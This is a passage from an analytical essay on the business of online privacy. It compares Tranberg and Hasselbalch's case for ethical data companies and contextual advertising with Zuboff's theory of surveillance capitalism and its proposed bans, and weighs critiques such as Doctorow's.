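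| Ello | A social network without advertising or a real-name rule | Became a network for artists and closed in 2023 |
| Jolla | Phones and a tablet with its own operating system | Failed to deliver most of the tablets its backers had ordered; former managers bought the business in 2023 and began taking orders for a new phone in 2025 |
| MeWe | A social network that promised not to track or profile users | Still running, with about 20 million users by its own count |
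| Protonet | A private cloud service for project work | Filed for insolvency in 2017 |

Many young technology companies fail, so two closures out of five don't show that privacy is bad for business. The type of product probably mattered more. Someone who moves to Proton can still write to friends who use Gmail, but someone who moved to Ello had to persuade those friends to join too. Ello closed even though, by its own figures, it had attracted 3,000 to 4,000 sign-ups an hour in 2014.

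The designer Aral Balkan, whose company Ind.ie also appears in the DataEthics chapter, had warned that ethical companies would not grow into billion-dollar giants. He thought they could last if they sold products to people and avoided venture capital. Proton, which sells subscriptions, shows that this kind of business can work, but it has not displaced the model Tranberg criticises.

In the third quarter of 2026, Google earned $63.35 billion from "Search and other", which is mostly advertising. That was 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports a 9% rise in advertising revenue at YouTube, which Google owns. Meta (2026), which earns nearly all its money from advertising, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter, up 26%. It showed more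 advertisements and charged more for them, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026).

Google earns part of its income by matching advertisements to search terms, which doesn't require a profile, so these sums overstate the income from tracking. They still show that neither customers nor advertisers have abandoned the model.

Apple, one of the companies whose sponsorship DataEthics.eu refuses, made the change that hurt trackers most. Since 2021 it has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites research that found this requirement reduced affected companies' revenue by 8% to 40%. Apple could do this because it controls the phone's default settings, a power none of the companies in the table had.

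### Advertising without profiles

Tranberg thinks websites have options besides tracking their readers or charging them. Her *4 Alternatives To The Current Creepy Digital Advertising Model* (DataEthics, 2020) presents four from a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Browsers could sort people into large interest groups, so that advertisers never see individuals. Websites could use only the data they collect from their own visitors. Publishers could sell advertising together, though Panoptykon warned that this might just produce more companies competing to track people. Or they could return to contextual advertising.

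She was most positive about contextual advertising. She wrote that it complies with the GDPR because it involves no profiling, and that the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant depend on it. She also cited the report's findings that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO increased its monthly advertising revenue by an average of 68% after switching, and that publishers working with a Norwegian contextual platform earned 2.3 times as much from contextual advertisements as from behavioural ones. She disclosed that the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, sponsored the report.

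Many websites sell each advertising space by automatic auction while the page loads. When the auction relies on tracking, the site sends bidders details that can include the reader's year of birth, gender and postcode, along with a cookie ID that lets them look up a profile. In a contextual auction, the site only has to send bidders the topic of the page.

The evidence on returns is promising but thin. In *The Potential of Contextual Advertising Compared with Tracking-based Personalised Advertising*, a paper for the German environmental and development group Germanwatch, Graf, Probst and colleagues (2025) put NPO's increase at between 9% and 27% a month, far below Tranberg's 68%. The two figures may cover different months. They also note that the *New York Times*, another favourite example, kept its European revenue up partly by using data on its own readers, so its advertising wasn't purely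 contextual.

Most of the other studies come from companies that sell contextual advertising. One found that viewers of contextually relevant video advertisements were 63% more likely to intend to buy than viewers of tracking-based ones. Another found that contextual advertisements cost 48% less per click. Graf and colleagues say that independent data are too scarce to settle the question. Results are also hard to measure because, without an identifier, an advertiser can count clicks but can't tell whether the person who saw an advertisement later bought the product.

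However, *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* cites a 2020 study in which people who had opted out of behavioural advertising brought in 52% less revenue than those who allowed it. This suggests that a publisher switching to contextual advertising alone could lose a lot of revenue. The study is weaker evidence about what would happen if every publisher switched, because advertisers in it could still spend their money on people they could track. Under a general ban on behavioural advertising, they would have to buy contextual space or advertise less, and nobody knows how they would divide their budgets.

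It is also unclear how well tracking serves advertisers now. Graf and colleagues cite stronger evidence than the blog post behind the book's 90% figure. A 2020 study for the British advertisers' association ISBA found that only half of advertisers' spending reached publishers, and it could not trace 15% of the money. A 2022 follow-up could trace all but 3%, but it had different participants.

Contextual advertising can also reach vulnerable people. A company can advertise weight-loss products beside an article on eating disorders, or alcohol on a site for people trying to stop drinking. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the ban on sensitive profiling doesn't cover such advertisements, because they use no personal data. So the woman who visited the Alzheimer's website might still see an advertisement for home care there, but it would stay on that page, and Facebook would have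 no record of her visit.

That protection depends on companies practising contextual advertising in the strict sense, and many don't. Google's "contextual targeting" can use recent browsing, according to Graf and colleagues. Another provider, Dstillery, trains its system on data from a panel of 100,000 people in each market, though it says it doesn't target them. Graf and colleagues call false claims of this kind "privacy washing", a criticism that resembles Hoepman's complaint about privacy by design. Kopp (2023) warns in *Is So-Called Contextual Advertising the Cure to Surveillance-Based “Behavioral” Advertising?* that contextual advertising could soon become as harmful as behavioural advertising, or more so, unless policymakers step in.

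*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) accepts that contextual advertising can be as bad in the worst case, but still strongly prefers it and considers its privacy probably "good enough". That seems right for strict contextual advertising, which removes the stored profile, though advertisers can still choose cruel places for their advertisements. Tranberg's 2020 post mentions neither problem.

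### Privacy for the elite

Hasselbalch and Tranberg expected prices to fall, making privacy available beyond the elite. That fall has partly happened. Firefox and DuckDuckGo are free, and Proton has a free version.

The large platforms have instead charged for privacy. In November 2023 Meta began charging Europeans €9.99 a month to use Facebook or Instagram on the web without advertisements, and those who didn't pay had to accept tracking. A year later it cut the price to €5.99 a month. Graf and colleagues object that such offers push people with little money towards accepting tracking. In *I will never pay for this* (2025), a study of how users see these "pay or ok" schemes, some participants said they would rather have contextual advertisements than either option.

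Regulators have done more than competitors to widen that choice. The European Commission fined Meta over the scheme, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to let Europeans use its services free while sharing less data and seeing ads that are less personalised.

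## How does her argument relate to the theory of surveillance capitalism?

Hasselbalch and Tranberg took one of their central ideas from Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She argues that companies chose the data-driven business model, so societies can replace it. Zuboff uses the term surveillance capitalism for the wider system, in which companies turn human experience into data and sell predictions of behaviour. She and Tranberg disagree mainly about the remedy. Tranberg expects ethical companies to win customers with help from the law, while Zuboff wants to outlaw the trade.

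### Zuboff's theory

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in 1944 that market economies depend on treating human life, nature and exchange as the commodities labour, land and money. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff adds private experience, which companies now claim as free raw material. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she explains how this began at Google.

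The process starts when a search engine records what people search for, along with their spelling, their location, the results they click and how long they stay. Google first stored this data haphazardly and ignored it. Its engineers then used it to improve the search results and to build tools such as spell check and translation. Zuboff doesn't object to this stage, because Google was using the data to make the service better.

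That changed when Google turned to advertising during the dotcom crisis. The company had more behavioural data than it needed to improve its service. It began using this excess, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", to match advertisements to individuals. In 2003 three of its computer scientists applied for a patent for methods of building user profiles. They wrote that they could infer missing details, even those people had withheld for privacy reasons. As an example, they suggested limiting an advertisement for prostate cancer screening to profiles marked "male" and "age 45 and over".

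The next step is prediction. Google gave its best advertising space to whoever was likely to pay it the most, which it estimated like this:

expected income per showing = price per click × estimated chance of a click

Suppose one shop offers Google $1.00 per click and another offers $0.60. If Google predicts a 2% chance of a click on the first shop's advertisement and a 5% chance on the second's, it expects to earn 2 cents per showing from the first and 3 cents from the second, so it shows the second. But if the second advertisement's true chance is only 3%, Google earns 1.8 cents per showing, less than it would have earned from the first. Better predictions therefore bring in more money, which gives Google a reason to collect more data.

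Zuboff says companies now trade predictions in "human futures markets", where advertisers were only the first big customers. In 2018 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, talked about combining data from the 100 million people in Ford vehicles with the information the company's financing business had on customers' incomes, jobs and marriages.

Finally, the seller gains a reason to shape behaviour, since a company can predict an action more reliably if it helps to cause it. Signe Agerskov, a researcher in blockchain ethics, reported on Zuboff's visit to Denmark in DataEthics.eu's *Zuboff* (2019). The example there is Pokémon Go, a phone game that worried Zuboff because it encourages players to walk to particular places. Hasselbalch and Tranberg had criticised the same game in 2016, but over the data it collected and its neglect of players' privacy.

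Zuboff cites the 3,590% rise in Google's revenue between 2001 and 2004 as evidence of how much money this made. That figure includes income from ordinary keyword advertisements and from the growing number of people using the search engine, so it doesn't show how much the surplus contributed.

### What the 2016 book took from her

Zuboff set out an early version of the theory in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. Hasselbalch and Tranberg cite it in the chapter on privacy and innovation that DataEthics published online. By their account, Zuboff said the industry giants had persuaded people to see the model as natural and their own data as worthless "exhaust". She called on European institutions and citizens to challenge the model.

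Hasselbalch and Tranberg use this idea to answer a common objection to regulation. In 2012 Matthew Fell of the CBI, a British business lobby, warned that the EU's planned data protection rules would restrict innovation and put European companies at a disadvantage. Hasselbalch and Tranberg reply that people see data protection as an obstacle because they assume digital innovation means finding new ways to collect and use data, and that a company can also innovate by protecting privacy.

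Zuboff addressed her appeal to institutions and citizens, while most of Hasselbalch and Tranberg's chapter is about companies such as Proton and Jolla. According to the book's web page, Hasselbalch and Tranberg created the idea of data ethics as a competitive advantage to support this alternative business movement.

They also use language that Zuboff rejects. They say that users pay with their data, but she sees no price and no economic exchange between Google and its users. Sophie Schau describes users as unpaid workers in DataEthics.eu's *The Internet is a Natural Habitat for Commercial Extraction* (2023), but Zuboff doesn't consider them workers. She also rejects the popular saying that the user is the product, and instead sees people as the source of the raw material.

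How we describe data collection affects which remedy we choose. If people are paying with data, they might need a better bargain, and if producing data is work, they might deserve wages. If companies are simply taking the data, as Zuboff believes, the obvious remedy is to stop them.

### Better companies or a ban

Zuboff's account gives a reason to doubt that ethical companies can win. As DataEthics.eu reports it, start-ups that sell predictions become profitable quickly and reassure investors, while those that don't often struggle to get funding. This fits Aral Balkan's advice that ethical companies avoid venture capital. But Zuboff's account doesn't explain every failure from the 2016 book, since Ello also had trouble persuading people's friends to move.

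Zuboff is equally doubtful about giving people ownership of their data, which she compares to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory. Owning the data you gave a company would not make you the owner of what it inferred from them. Poor people would also be under pressure to sell, and she mentions Google contractors who persuaded homeless people to sell images of their faces for $5. Inference is also a problem for the personal data stores Tranberg supports, because an insurer allowed to read a blood test could keep its prediction about the customer's health after deleting the test.

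Zuboff instead proposes that people have a legal right to decide whether their experience becomes data at all, and that governments ban the trade in predictions, as they ban the sale of human organs. She had already written in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) that democracies could outlaw surveillance capitalism because it is an economic creation, not a technology.

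Zuboff later shifted her emphasis towards data collection. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022) describes four stages in which companies turn behaviour into a commodity, concentrate knowledge in their own hands, learn to influence behaviour remotely and finally gain power over governments. Each stage depends on the one before, so she considers measures such as content moderation too late to work. She wants to abolish "secret massive-scale extraction" of data, which would also leave companies with much less data for predictions.

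Zuboff has more faith in consumers than her call for a ban suggests. She says majorities supported more privacy and control in 46 of 48 prominent surveys between 2008 and 2016, and calls surveillance capitalism a market failure that real competition would end. Rob Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, describes a similar belief in her earlier work with James Maxmin. In Zuboff and Maxmin's history of capitalism, consumers' desires come first, and entrepreneurs such as Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford succeed by meeting those desires. Tranberg hopes privacy companies will succeed in the same way.

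The evidence is awkward for both Tranberg and Zuboff. Zuboff cites the 2015 University of Pennsylvania study, in which 91% of Americans disagreed that a discount was a fair trade for data collected without their knowledge. But in the same study, better-informed people were more likely to accept such a deal. If they accepted out of resignation, a good alternative might change their minds, but information alone probably wouldn't.

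### Has Tranberg moved towards prohibition?

In her 2020 post on alternatives to tracking, published by DataEthics, Tranberg quotes the Panoptykon Foundation's call for the EU to prohibit tracking and targeting people across websites. She doesn't call for a ban herself, but she says that, according to the Belgian data authorities, behavioural advertising in its current form is illegal. If they are right, strictly enforcing existing law, as she has long wanted, could achieve much of what a ban would. The post doesn't make clear whether she would support new legislation, though she may have addressed this in her newspaper columns.

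Other European organisations have been more explicit. In 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report details threats to consumers from surveillance-based advertising* noted that the European Parliament and the EU's data protection supervisor had already called for phasing out and banning such advertising. *Personalised Advertising* (2025), by the German consumer federation vzbv, called for an EU ban on tracking and profiling for advertising and said that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act were not enough.

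Zuboff cites supporting figures from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Advertising auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, compared with 376 times for the average European. European law may explain some of the difference, but 376 is still a lot for a region with strict rules on consent.

### One pregnant customer, three remedies

Suppose a shop like Target notices that a woman with a loyalty card has started buying unscented lotion and vitamin supplements, and infers that she is pregnant. It wants to send her vouchers for nappies. A pram maker would also pay for her name.

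With user control, she could refuse to let the shop link her purchases to her name, or delete her purchase history. If she did this early enough, she would get no vouchers and the pram maker would not get her name. But she would have to realise that buying lotion and vitamins could reveal her pregnancy, and she might lose her loyalty discount. The shop could also keep its guess that she was pregnant if her control covered only the purchases. The GDPR partly closes this gap, since it covers information that companies infer about identifiable people and lets those people object to direct marketing. She can use these rights most effectively if she knows about the guess.

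Under privacy by design, the shop would never build the purchase history. It could count the bottles of lotion it sold without recording who bought them, and offer nappy vouchers to everyone. There would be no guess that she is pregnant for her father to discover in the post or for a hacker to steal. This protects her best, and she doesn't have to do anything. But the shop has to choose it, and a shop that expects to make money from pregnant customers has a good reason not to.

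A ban on selling predictions would stop the deal with the pram maker and prevent data brokers from selling lists of women who are probably pregnant. It could also remove "Pregnancy" from the nearly 400 categories that online advertising auctions use to describe people. Zuboff warns that such categories could help someone track down women seeking abortions in American states that have criminalised them.

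A ban on the trade in predictions alone would not stop the vouchers, because the shop uses its prediction to sell its own nappies and doesn't sell the prediction to anybody. The most famous case of predictive marketing would therefore still be legal. Zuboff's 2022 proposal goes further because it deals with collection, but a shop that openly records purchases under its loyalty scheme could deny that it collects anything secretly.

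A ban would also need a careful definition. Facebook mostly sells the chance to show people an advertisement and keeps the prediction to itself, so a law against selling predictions might not cover it. A law covering every paid service that uses predictions about people could include credit scoring and fraud checks. Zuboff's comparison with organs doesn't help much here, because organs are easier to define.

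Governments could combine a ban with privacy by design, since the ban would limit what happens after the shop makes its guess and privacy by design would prevent the guess. But they would have to require a stricter form of privacy by design than Article 25 of the GDPR does, because Article 25 lets the shop choose its purpose for processing data.

### Can companies absorb data ethics?

Agerskov's article also summarises *Owning Ethics*, a paper by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd about ethics in Silicon Valley. They argue that technology companies treat ethics as a problem for skilled engineers to solve with better products, checklists and metrics. The employees responsible for ethics can often suggest only changes that don't hurt profits. According to DataEthics.eu, one interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. Hasselbalch and Tranberg predicted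 almost the opposite. A company that values ethics only as a way to avoid scandals has no reason to give up a profitable form of tracking that nobody complains about.

Hasselbalch has since focused more on power. In her 2021 book *Data Ethics of Power*, written without Tranberg, she asks whose interests data systems serve and how they distribute power in society. These questions are harder for a company to answer with a checklist. For example, a shop could tell customers exactly how it predicts pregnancies and still have a large advantage over them in what it knows.

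Tranberg can reply that Metcalf and colleagues studied companies that already had a business model to protect. Proton sells subscriptions, so it makes money by protecting privacy and doesn't need an ethics officer to defend privacy against advertising interests. She also wants the GDPR and competition law enforced, so she isn't relying on companies' goodwill. In her 2023 report with Oehlenschlager, she listed ethical self-promotion among the ways big tech buys influence.

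This is a good defence of the small companies in the 2016 book. It is a weaker defence of the prediction that ordinary companies would adopt data ethics because it pays. An ordinary company can get much of the reputational benefit from a policy statement, and customers can rarely check whether the company follows it.

### Does Zuboff overestimate prediction?

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' boasts to advertisers too seriously. In his view, targeting mostly helps sellers find people who already want something, such as a new fridge. He thinks big tech's power comes mainly from monopoly, which leaves people with few alternatives. He wants governments to break up the companies and require their services to work with competitors'.

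Some of Zuboff's evidence is open to this criticism. She cites a Facebook document that mentions more than six million predictions per second, but that figure doesn't measure how many were right. The 2003 patent shows what Google's scientists hoped to do, and companies benefit from making their inventions sound effective.

But her argument doesn't require very accurate predictions. In the auction example, a slightly better estimate of the chance of a click is worth a lot when Google repeats the calculation billions of times. Her claim that companies can steer people's behaviour needs much stronger evidence, because an advertiser can profit from finding likely buyers without changing what anyone wants.

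The charge that Zuboff neglects monopoly is less fair. Her 2022 paper describes the largest companies as an oligopoly, and she accepts that breaking them up could solve real competition problems. But she doubts that it would end surveillance, since smaller companies could continue the same business. The advertising auctions give her view some support, because Google alone sends data to 4,698 companies in the United States.

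Little of this weakens Tranberg's case. Her complaint about lost control doesn't depend on accurate predictions, because a shop that wrongly decides a woman is pregnant has still used her purchases in a way she didn't expect. On monopoly, Tranberg is closer to Doctorow than to Zuboff, because she has asked for stronger competition enforcement since at least 2016. A ban on profiling would not remove the need for that enforcement. Google could delete every profile and still dominate search advertising, because people would still type what they wanted into its search engine.
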